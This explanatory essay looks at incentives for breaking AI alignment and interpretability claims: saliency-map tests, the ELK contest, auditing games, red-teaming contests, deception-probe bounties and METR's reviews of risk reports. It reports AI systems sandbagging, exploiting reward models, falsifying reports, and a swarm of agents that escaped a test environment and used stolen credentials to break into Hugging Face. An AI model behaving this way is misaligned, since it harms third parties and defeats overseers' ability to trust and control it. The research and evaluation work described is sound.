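Small payments can make people perform worse than no payment. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave students a test of 50 questions. Students who were paid nothing per answer got about 28 right on average. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel, a few US cents, for each correct answer got only about 23, while those who earned a full shekel got about 35. The token payment seems to have crowded out some of the students' other reasons for trying, and the larger one more than made up for that loss.

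Knuth's $2.56 reward didn't put people off, contrary to what the experiment would suggest, probably because nobody mistook it for a wage. Carlini's offer of a dinner for breaking a defense may appeal to people for the same reason. But answering test questions is very different from checking a book or a paper, so the experiment is only weak evidence about either.

Larger payments work in software security. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened after Google raised its rewards in July 2024, by up to 200% for the most serious bugs. Google received more valuable reports, partly because experienced searchers shifted to these bugs and partly because skilled newcomers joined. Many of these people already treat the search as paid work, so money may crowd out less intrinsic motivation.

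There is less evidence about errors in papers. In *Bug Bounty Program*, Arslan offers rewards for finding mistakes in his own work, from a beer for a typo to 10 euros for a coding error that changes a number in a supplement. His earlier form for anonymous reports, which paid nothing, had brought in only one report. Poldrack, a Stanford professor, said he took on the first ERROR review because it "sounded fun", and he presumably doesn't need the fee. A postdoc might need the money, but the fee is small compared with the career risk.

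Digital Science's *The TL;DR on… ERROR* raises the worry that cash will lead people to look for errors for profit rather than to help science. That matters less if an independent judge confirms each error before anyone gets a bonus, although people may still prefer errors that are easy to find. ERROR publishes its reviews with the reviewers' names, so they can get some professional credit as well as the money. The two rewards seem to work together, since the fee pays for time a reviewer might not otherwise be able to spare.

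AI may weaken prestige as a motive more than cash does. A certificate from Knuth used to be good evidence that its owner had read a difficult book very carefully, but it no longer is if a model can find 200 errors to report in one email. Checking the reports is now harder than finding the errors, and Knuth insists on doing the checking himself.

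## Attempts to break alignment and interpretability claims

Alignment research aims to produce AI systems that do what their developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Interpretability research aims to show what happens inside a model, so that people can tell why it gave an answer or whether it is hiding something. Nobody has a list of a model's real goals or the correct explanation of its answer, so critics in these fields can seldom check a claim by recomputing a number, as ERROR's reviewers often did, and have had to find other ways to decide who is right.

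### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer. If a model labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the beak and wings, a developer may conclude that the model has learned to recognize birds rather than branches. The simplest maps show the size of the gradient of the label's score at each pixel. Guided backpropagation also works backward through the network but discards negative values at each layer, which gives sharper outlines.

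People had mostly judged these maps by how sensible they looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues found a test that doesn't require knowing the correct map. If a map explains what a model has learned, it should change when someone destroys what the model has learned. They illustrated this with a model that has two inputs,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

whose gradient map is simply (w₁, w₂). If the trained weights are (3, 1), the map shows that the first input matters three times as much as the second. Replacing the weights with random numbers changes the map by exactly as much.

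For real networks, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and compared the saliency maps before and after. They did this for the whole network at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or for a single layer while leaving the others trained. In a second test, they trained a model on the same pictures with shuffled labels, so it couldn't learn how the pictures related to their true labels. They compared maps using three similarity measures, including SSIM, which the InstaHide contest later used to score recovered pictures.

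Some maps barely changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. An edge detector, which outlines whatever is in a photograph without using the classifier, can also produce a convincing map. A developer who relied on one of the failed methods might therefore have seen a clear outline of a bird without learning anything about the model.

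This was nearly a break. The methods' inventors hadn't claimed that their maps would change with the weights, so the critics had to supply that criterion, just as Carlini's team had to supply a criterion for privacy when attacking InstaHide. But it is hard to see how a map could explain a model without meeting that criterion, and anyone can run the test.

The outcome of the weight test depends on the pictures used, however. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) ran the test on pictures that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each model had to name, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a model with random weights. Plain gradients also passed, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer either method. The 2018 results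 still hold for the pictures used then, but they don't show that guided backpropagation's maps never depend on the model.

Adebayo and colleagues' critique earned them a NeurIPS paper and, more unusually, produced a test that other researchers now run on their own work. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes a new kind of image classifier, follows their procedure and presents the low similarity between maps as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses. Low similarity doesn't establish this, because a map can change with the weights and still be misleading. Few refutations elsewhere in machine learning have led to a routine test. It probably helped that this one was easy to run and, like the award-winning attacks on defenses, applied to a whole family of methods.

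### The contest on latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, ran a contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem that nobody could yet test on a real system. Suppose an AI controls the locks and traps of a vault that holds a diamond. It predicts what the security cameras will show, and its owners train it to keep the diamond on screen. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the cameras. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but its owners see nothing wrong. ELK is the problem of getting the AI to tell them what it knows.

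The obvious approach is to train a "reporter" to answer questions using the AI's internal state, rewarding it for correct answers in cases where people know the truth. The reporter could score perfectly in training either by reporting what the AI knows or by predicting what a person watching the cameras would believe. These strategies give different answers only when the cameras mislead people, and in those cases nobody can supply the right answer.

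Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample the organization had already described. A "breaker" would need a new counterexample to make the strategy fail. One strategy is to favor the simpler reporter, on the assumption that imitating a person is complicated. A breaker could respond that the AI may represent the world so differently from people that translating its knowledge into human terms is even more complicated. The strategy would then pick the reporter that imitates a person.

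The first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 main prizes averaged about $7,800, and the largest was less than half the advertised maximum of $50,000. ARC found some new ideas and counterexamples among the entries, but said that most explored approaches it had already considered.

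A prize meant that ARC had to look for a new objection, not that someone had solved the problem. The money went mainly to people proposing strategies, and ARC did most of the breaking itself. ARC had also written the problem and judged the entries. Knuth has the same combination of roles, but readers can usually check whether he has made a mistake, whereas they may disagree about whether an imagined AI is possible.

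ARC wanted a strategy that would work in the worst case, so one plausible story in which a proposed strategy failed was enough to reject it. This demanding standard is useful for finding hidden assumptions. But such a counterexample shows only that a strategy is not guaranteed to work, and the strategy might still work well on the systems people build.

The entrants built on one another's ideas, which made credit hard to divide. One winner estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without someone else's earlier comment, and suggested giving the commenter 25% of his prize. He used the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. The commenter adds nothing if he joins first and half of the winner's chance of success if he joins second, which averages to a quarter.

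### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

At every step, a language model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single idea. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite the list x as a sum of a few recognizable parts,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Here b is a fixed starting point, each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each f is the strength of that direction, which is usually zero. Researchers call the parts features and hope each one stands for a concept, such as French text or a request for illegal help. Training minimizes the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths.

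The penalty keeps most strengths at zero but also makes the others too small. Suppose the correct strength of one feature is 10, its direction has length 1, and λ is 2. Minimizing (10 − f)² + 2f gives f = 9. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues avoided much of this shrinkage by having one part of the autoencoder choose the features and another set their strengths (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, NeurIPS 2024). For a given number of active features, their version reconstructed the model's internal state more accurately.

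In 2025 much of the same Google DeepMind team tested whether such features were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that multiplies each number in x by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe did better, although the team had reason to hope that features corresponding to real concepts would cope better with unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used only one feature couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 could, but it still did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team announced that it was giving less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, at least for the moment.

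In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), including two of the DeepMind researchers, ran a broader set of tests. They looked at conditions that should have favored sparse autoencoders, such as very few examples or many wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage. Several results looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared each time they found a strong enough simple method to compare with. They noted that earlier successes came mostly from detailed studies of single examples, with comparisons of varying rigor, and that surprisingly few people had published negative results.

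None of this contradicts the main result about the gated version, which concerned how accurately it reconstructs a model's internal state. The DeepMind experiment was a null result, but it weakened the common inference that a more accurate autoencoder must be more useful. One of the researchers later explained that the change of priorities wasn't based on this experiment alone. Other attempts at practical uses had also failed, and the features had known defects, such as leaving out some concepts.

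People who still use sparse autoencoders reply that the critics tested them on the wrong tasks. Kenny Peng and colleagues argue in "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts" (2025) that the failures come from tasks where the researchers already knew what they were looking for. This reply has some merit, because a linear probe needs labelled examples and so can't find a concept that nobody has thought to label.

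Discovery is much harder to score because someone has to decide whether a newly found concept is there. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by generating artificial data from features they chose. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial features may not resemble those in a language model, and a tool that finds few features could still find important ones. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that a list of features covers everything a model represents.

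Kantamneni and colleagues published their negative results at ICML. The DeepMind team published its findings as an informal post because it didn't think they would make a good paper. The post may have been more persuasive than most null results because the team had helped develop the method. When someone can't get a method to work, readers usually suspect that they didn't know how to use it. The team's members also had secure jobs and earlier publications on the subject, so they could do without another paper.

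### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can score attempts to discover something in a real language model by hiding it there first. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that grades answers during training, even when the reward model graded answers wrongly. They gave it documents describing supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model began adding chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. It also exploited some biases that the documents described but that it had not been trained to exploit.

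Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing what objective Anthropic had planted. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth could only put questions to the model, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find it. With so few teams, some of the difference may have come from skill or luck.

The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, which supports the view that autoencoders are better for discovery than for detection. But the auditors also found revealing material by searching the training data, so the game doesn't show that autoencoders were necessary. The game may also have been easier than a real audit, because Anthropic had planted the objective partly through documents that the auditors could find. A goal that emerges by accident in ordinary training might leave no such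 evidence.

A failed search can be more informative when the flaw was planted, as in a test of a bounty. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), a red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on a test to hide an ability. A blue team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Questioning the models didn't work because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model well. Training them briefly on a single correct demonstration restored their full abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which would have caused false alarms.

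Auditing games test the claim that a set of auditing methods can find a certain kind of hidden problem. Because the people who hid the problem know the answer, the claim is about as open to refutation as any in alignment research. The auditors in Anthropic's game earned shared credit, with members of the teams among the paper's 35 authors, rather than a prize or a reputation for beating someone else's system.

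### OpenAI's contest for undiscovered flaws

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone could download and run. On the same day it launched a contest to find new flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, with a prize fund of $500,000, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The contest ran for three weeks on Kaggle. OpenAI listed some categories of interest, such as deception, sabotage, sandbagging and cheating to get a higher reward, but let entrants choose what to look for.

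Each team could submit up to five findings and had to provide reproducible experiments, a file of results in a set format, and an explanation of its methods and threat model. A panel of experts judged how serious, widespread and new each problem was, and how well the evidence held up. This process is much closer to reviewing a paper than to checking a jailbreak. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that the contest asked for "novel" vulnerabilities, so a careful demonstration that a known flaw was worse than people thought could have been at a disadvantage, as it would be at a conference.

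The entries reported a wide range of flaws, but they weren't strictly breaks, because OpenAI hadn't claimed that the model was free of these problems. Nils Durner received an honorable mention for work on how the model behaves when it appears to recognize a test. Durner writes in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that the jury called it "particularly interesting work in evaluation-aware sandbagging". A team from Munich examined safeguards that rely on the model's own reasoning. The company Holistic AI looked at what can go wrong when the model is part of a larger system of agents.

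Over 5,900 people took part and more than 600 teams competed, so the prize fund came to about $830 per team at most. Prestige was probably a large part of the attraction. The Munich team's research center, MCML, published a notice congratulating its members on reaching the top 20 (*Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge*, 2025). Holistic AI announced its place in the top ten in a press release that also promoted its software. Prizewinners and honorable mentions presented their work at a closing symposium, where researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic gave talks (Durner, *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*). Entrants in OpenAI's secret biological bounties can't get this kind of public recognition. The drawback of openness is that OpenAI can't repair the copies of gpt-oss-20b that people have already downloaded.

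### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies also make claims about the overall danger from their models, which are far broader than any claim a contest has tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its previous report had rated this risk "very low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior. Others concern how likely monitoring and other safeguards would be to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned.

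In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, published an assessment of this argument titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, ran no tests of their own, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

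Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

The reason for the agreement matters, because a reviewer can accept this year's conclusion and still find the argument inadequate for next year's models. Suppose m is the chance that a model is severely misaligned and nobody has noticed, and h is the chance that such a model would cause a catastrophe. The risk is then m · h. To use invented numbers, if m is 20% and h is 1%, the risk is 0.2%, which someone might fairly call low. If a more capable model raises h to 30%, the risk becomes 6%, although m has not changed.

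In the spring, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

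That earlier review was clearly a refutation, even though METR thought the conclusion was true. It also had some practical effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

This work gives METR influence and access that outside critics rarely get, but METR depends on Anthropic for both. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. This time METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions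 leave readers unable to check the conclusions.

Another review published the same day came closer to a direct contradiction. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed that threshold already. People can dispute whether a model has crossed a stated threshold, but no such threshold defines "low" risk from misalignment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that others can "cleanly verify or falsify", and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

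The October review partly refutes the report but does not break it. Jurkovic and colleagues produced no counterexample, and it isn't clear what one would look like, since a serious incident can happen even when the risk is low. The claim that Anthropic would probably have noticed severe misalignment needs better evidence than the report provides. The conclusion that the risk was low still holds for the models the report covered, mostly because of what those models couldn't yet do.

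## Whether the same rewards would work in alignment research

Alignment researchers could offer prizes, publications and awards for breaking one another's claims, as people in computer security already do. The argument that this would help has five premises:

1. When people can earn money or credit by breaking claims, they produce more breaks worth having.
2. Researchers can state important alignment claims precisely enough for someone to break them.
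3. People with no stake in a dispute can judge whether a break succeeded.
4. Enough people have the skill, resources and independence to do the work.
5. Researchers and developers change what they do after a break.

If any of these is plainly false, the rewards will achieve little. But most are partly true, and organizers can choose a kind of reward that relies less on the doubtful ones.

### Rewards and trivial attacks

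Rewards attract effort, as Google found when it raised its payments for software bugs. But people paid for each success will look for the easiest ones. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreak research has no general standard for which attacks count as valid or new.

Lie detectors can also be attacked with little effort. If a user asks a model to play someone who believes the Earth is flat, the model will say false things without deceiving the user. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight published probes on characters who contradict the facts, and reports failures on this kind of role-play. It also notes that some probes presented as deception detectors were trained on examples of lying in general. Whether a false alarm on a fictional character refutes the developers' claim therefore depends on what they said the probe detects. An entrant paid per success could submit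 hundreds of such characters, but the organizers would learn little after the first.

Organizers can limit this by paying once for each distinct flaw, but then someone has to decide which flaws are distinct. Trivial attacks are less of a problem for academic credit, because conferences seldom accept a routine break of one defense. The refutations track that Schaeffer and colleagues propose would also reject critiques that only dispute attribution or pick at minor details. So trivial attacks are mainly a reason to design cash prizes carefully.

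### Narrow claims and important ones

People want to know whether a model would deceive them. Researchers can break a claim about this only if it specifies a model, a kind of deception and a set of situations, but a claim that narrow may no longer be what anyone wanted to know. Schwinn and colleagues favor narrow problems, but they acknowledge that progress on a simplified task can create a false sense of security and that a narrow solution may be obsolete once models improve. They also expect that most threats from new uses of AI will have no formal definition.

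At least for deception, narrow claims may be more accurate than broad ones. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The best single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUC by only 0.032 over their baseline, while matching a probe to each kind raised it by 0.108. They conclude that organizations should define the threats they care about and use a probe suited to each.

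The larger figure is an upper limit, because the researchers matched the probes after seeing the results. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that someone who knew the kind of deception in advance could reach that figure. But a company may not know how its model would deceive it, so a set of narrow claims could all be true and still not cover the kind of deception the model uses.

Some broad claims are already close to breakable. In November 2026, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming, began a project on whether OpenAI's models engage in subversion, meaning attempts to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess:

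- Training did not incentivize subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

One confirmed attempt during a test would disprove the claim about evaluations, and one in OpenAI's records would disprove the claim about internal use. A critic could disprove the claim about reasoning with a case of subversion that left no detectable reasoning, but would have to find it without relying on the model's reasoning. The claim about training is harder to disprove because it concerns causes, and a model might attempt subversion for reasons unrelated to the rewards it received.

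The claims all need an agreed definition of subversion too, and critics outside OpenAI can't search its records. Still, the four claims show that researchers can state at least some important claims in a form that evidence could contradict.

### Deciding whether a model was deceptive

Deception is much harder to check than an adversarial picture, because a judge has to know something about what the model believed and was trying to do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they would need to evaluate a detector, because they can rarely label an answer as deceptive or honest with confidence. If an AI agent reports that it ran some tests when it didn't, it may be lying or it may have lost track of what it did. So the developer of a deception probe and a critic could agree on every measurement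 and still disagree about whether the probe had failed.

Organizers could ask another language model to decide, but Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which such judges were often only slightly better than random guessing. Updating the judge can also change the results. Rando and colleagues add that people can attack the judge, and a cash prize would give them a reason to do so.

The best reply is that organizers can plant the deception, as Anthropic did with a hidden objective, so that they know the answer in advance. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda find several proposed ways around the problem useful but insufficient on their own. They seem right, because testing a detector on a planted lie shows whether it can find that lie, but we have to assume that lies a model comes up with by itself would look similar. The premise about judging outcomes is probably the weakest of the five.

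### The cost of checking

Researchers broke more than 50 published image defenses with adaptive attacks. Schwinn and colleagues doubt that critics will do the same to language model defenses, because the models are expensive to run and automated attacks on them are inefficient. They expect many researchers to lack the resources or the incentive to check other people's work.

They made this prediction in 2025, and part of it already looks too pessimistic. AI agents can now design attacks on language models by themselves, which saves a lot of labor, though the computing still costs money. Researchers can also test many claims on small open models. *Rift* (2026), for example, reports experiments on detecting lies in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the leading models. But a result for a small model may not hold for a large one.

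Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies make proprietary models easier to study by keeping fixed versions available to researchers for a guaranteed period. They compare academics to independent "white-hat" hackers, who are free to challenge a system because they don't have to sell it. But academics are less free than this comparison suggests if they need a company's permission to see the system. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

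### The dismissals at OpenAI

Critics may also depend on people inside the company to explain what they are looking at. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how uncertain that help can be.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation.

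OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details but said its work required a high degree of trust, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

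The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along. Korbak said separately that he was told the problem was the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, senior people at OpenAI supported this work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company to revoke that access. The letter says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied being the source of a leak to The Information about model designs that are harder to monitor.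 Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear at the time and whether the researchers followed them. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the results of the investigation, which OpenAI has not described in any detail. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect some information, especially after a break-in. The researchers may have acted in good faith and still broken a rule.

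Whoever is right, employees now have reason to be careful about helping outside critics. Korbak and colleagues fear that the firings have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They had an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the effect, but the fear is reasonable if people don't know which conversations could get them fired. Whichever account is true, it would help if OpenAI set out how employees may work with external safety organizations, as Korbak and colleagues requested. Even a $25,000 prize for outsiders wouldn't solve this problem, because it wouldn't make up for an employee's lost career.

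### What happens after a break

In response to the attacks on image defenses, researchers wrote checklists and set up public leaderboards. As Schwinn and colleagues describe, the leaderboards ran standard attacks on every entry and barred defenses that were hard to evaluate, such as those relying on randomness.

Breaking a proprietary model may have a less lasting effect. In 2023, researchers found that attacks designed on open models also worked on leading proprietary ones. Some companies soon updated their models to resist these attacks, but Schwinn and colleagues say it is still unclear whether they fixed the underlying weakness or merely hid it. Other researchers couldn't learn from the fix, so a prize does more good if the developer agrees in advance to explain what it changed.

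### A bounty on a deception probe

Suppose a team claims that "this probe detects deceptive answers with 95% accuracy". The probe reads a language model's internal state and produces a score, and it flags any answer whose score is above some threshold. Let d be the share of deceptive answers it flags, f the share of honest answers it flags by mistake, and s the share of all answers that are deceptive. Its accuracy is

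s · d + (1 − s) · (1 − f).

If 5% of answers are deceptive, a probe that never flags anything is 95% accurate. The claim needs to be rewritten so that a useless probe can't satisfy it:

for every permitted set of conversations, d ≥ 0.95 and f ≤ 0.05.

A probe that meets both conditions is at least 95% accurate whatever the value of s. The claim also covers every permitted set of conversations, so a critic can disprove it by finding one set on which the probe fails.

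| Term | What the bounty specifies |
|---|---|
| Data | One open model, trained by the organizers to lie about whether it ran a safety check whenever the user mentions a deadline |
| Permitted changes | Any task or wording in ordinary language, but no changes to the model or probe and no requests to lie or play a character |
| Threshold | Published in advance and fixed; an entrant wins if the probe misses at least 50 of 500 new deceptive answers or flags at least 50 of 500 new honest ones |
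| Judge | A neutral organization, which generates new conversations by the entrant's method and compares the model's answers with a log of its actions |
| Price | $20,000 for the first win, and $1,000 each for up to 15 registered teams that report what they tried and how long it took |

The organizers can tell from the log whether the model ran the check, so they don't need another model to judge. They would also confirm beforehand that the model almost always reports the truth when there is no deadline, which makes an honest mistake an unlikely explanation for its false answers.

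Some of the honest conversations must also mention a deadline, or the probe could succeed just by detecting deadlines. In *Rift*, a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but it may similarly have learned only to recognize the format the lies shared. Letting entrants change the format is a good way to test this.

A bounty must fix the threshold because a probe with a good overall score can still have a poor detection rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the cases, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The probe also read the internal state of a different model as that model replayed the agents' work, so a bounty should specify which model the probe reads.

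Even the 5% false-alarm rate in the rewritten claim would be too high for many uses. If 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, the probe would catch 95 of them but also flag 4,995 honest ones, so only about 2% of the flagged answers would be deceptive. A developer who plans to monitor a model's everyday work would need a much lower false-alarm rate and should state that rate in the claim.

An entrant is very unlikely to win by luck under these rules. A probe that really catches 95% of deceptive answers would miss 50 or more out of 500 less than once in 200,000 tries. The same rules will also let some false claims survive. If the probe really catches only 92%, the claim is wrong, but an entrant would have only about a 6% chance of proving it on a single try.

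Suppose a team expects to spend $3,500 in time and computing and receives $1,000 for its report. Risking the remaining $2,500 for a $20,000 prize is worthwhile if the team has at least a one-in-eight chance of winning. The reports are also worth paying for because they show how hard the unsuccessful teams tried.

A win would show that the claim is false for this model, this probe and these conversations, but not that the deception is undetectable. The organizers could investigate that with a method from *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), training a new probe on half of the winning conversations and testing it on the other half. If the new probe works, the information was there and the original probe missed it. If it also fails, the problem may lie with this whole type of probe, which would be a more important finding.

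An unclaimed prize would establish less than a claimed one. If 15 teams worked independently and each had a 10% chance of finding an existing weakness, all of them would miss it about 21% of the time. Even if the probe has no such weakness, it may have learned to detect only the kind of lie that the organizers trained into one model. A lie that a model tells to achieve a goal might leave different traces. The contest also tests the probe against people trying to fool it, so it provides little evidence about how the probe would perform on a model that has learned to evade it.

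### Four designs

Organizers can reward criticism in at least four ways, and each relies on different premises.

| Design | Relies heavily on | Relies less on |
|---|---|---|
| Contests with planted flaws | Planted flaws resembling natural ones | Outside judgment, since the organizers know the answer |
| Failure conditions stated by authors in advance | Breakable claims, and people willing to test them | Persuading a judge after the fact |
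| Reserved conference credit | Researchers responding to prestige, and fair reviewers | Exact claims, since reviewers can accept an argument |
| Salaried critics | Independence from the company they examine | Rewards for each break |

Contests with planted flaws have the clearest outcomes. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies supply the targets, such as models trained to hide a key, because academics don't know enough about proprietary safeguards to imitate them. Anthropic piloted the general idea in its 2025 auditing game. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's doubts about labelling deception apply here, since a fair and well-run contest can still have an unrealistic target.

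Stating failure conditions in advance takes much less work, because a paper only needs an added paragraph describing the result that would show its claims were wrong. Carlini asked for something like this when he objected that InstaHide's claims weren't falsifiable, and Schaeffer and colleagues quote him in support of their proposed track. Schwinn and colleagues came close to doing it. They promised to re-examine their arguments a year or more after publication and invited people who disagreed to help, but they didn't specify what would count as being wrong.

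If papers must state failure conditions, authors could choose ones that will never occur. Reviewers could catch the worst cases, just as they can reject a defense with an unreasonable threat model. The requirement might also discourage useful exploratory research on new threats, which often begins before anyone can define those threats. It would be better to apply it only to papers that claim a method is safe or reliable. Somebody also has to run the test, so this design works best with a bounty or a promise of publication.

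Conferences could reserve credit for refutations as well as breaks, which would suit alignment research because many of its disputes are about interpretation. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest piloting their proposed track to see whether it works. The new reproducibility track at NeurIPS is a partial test, though it concentrates on whether results hold up.

The bigger limitation for alignment is that many of the claims that most need checking never appear at a conference. Anthropic's risk report was a company document, and METR published its review on its own website. A conference could accept a critique of such a document as an ordinary paper, but it couldn't attach a correction to a document it hadn't published.

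Salaried critics can examine these documents and the records behind them, and their employers pay them whether or not they find a flaw. In early 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but the statement is much better than leaving the redactions unexplained.

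OpenAI began a more ambitious pilot in November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire will examine its models and safeguards. The organizations' contracts differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

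Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was due to start a six-week project with OpenAI in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the participants, decides on requests for more access, and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

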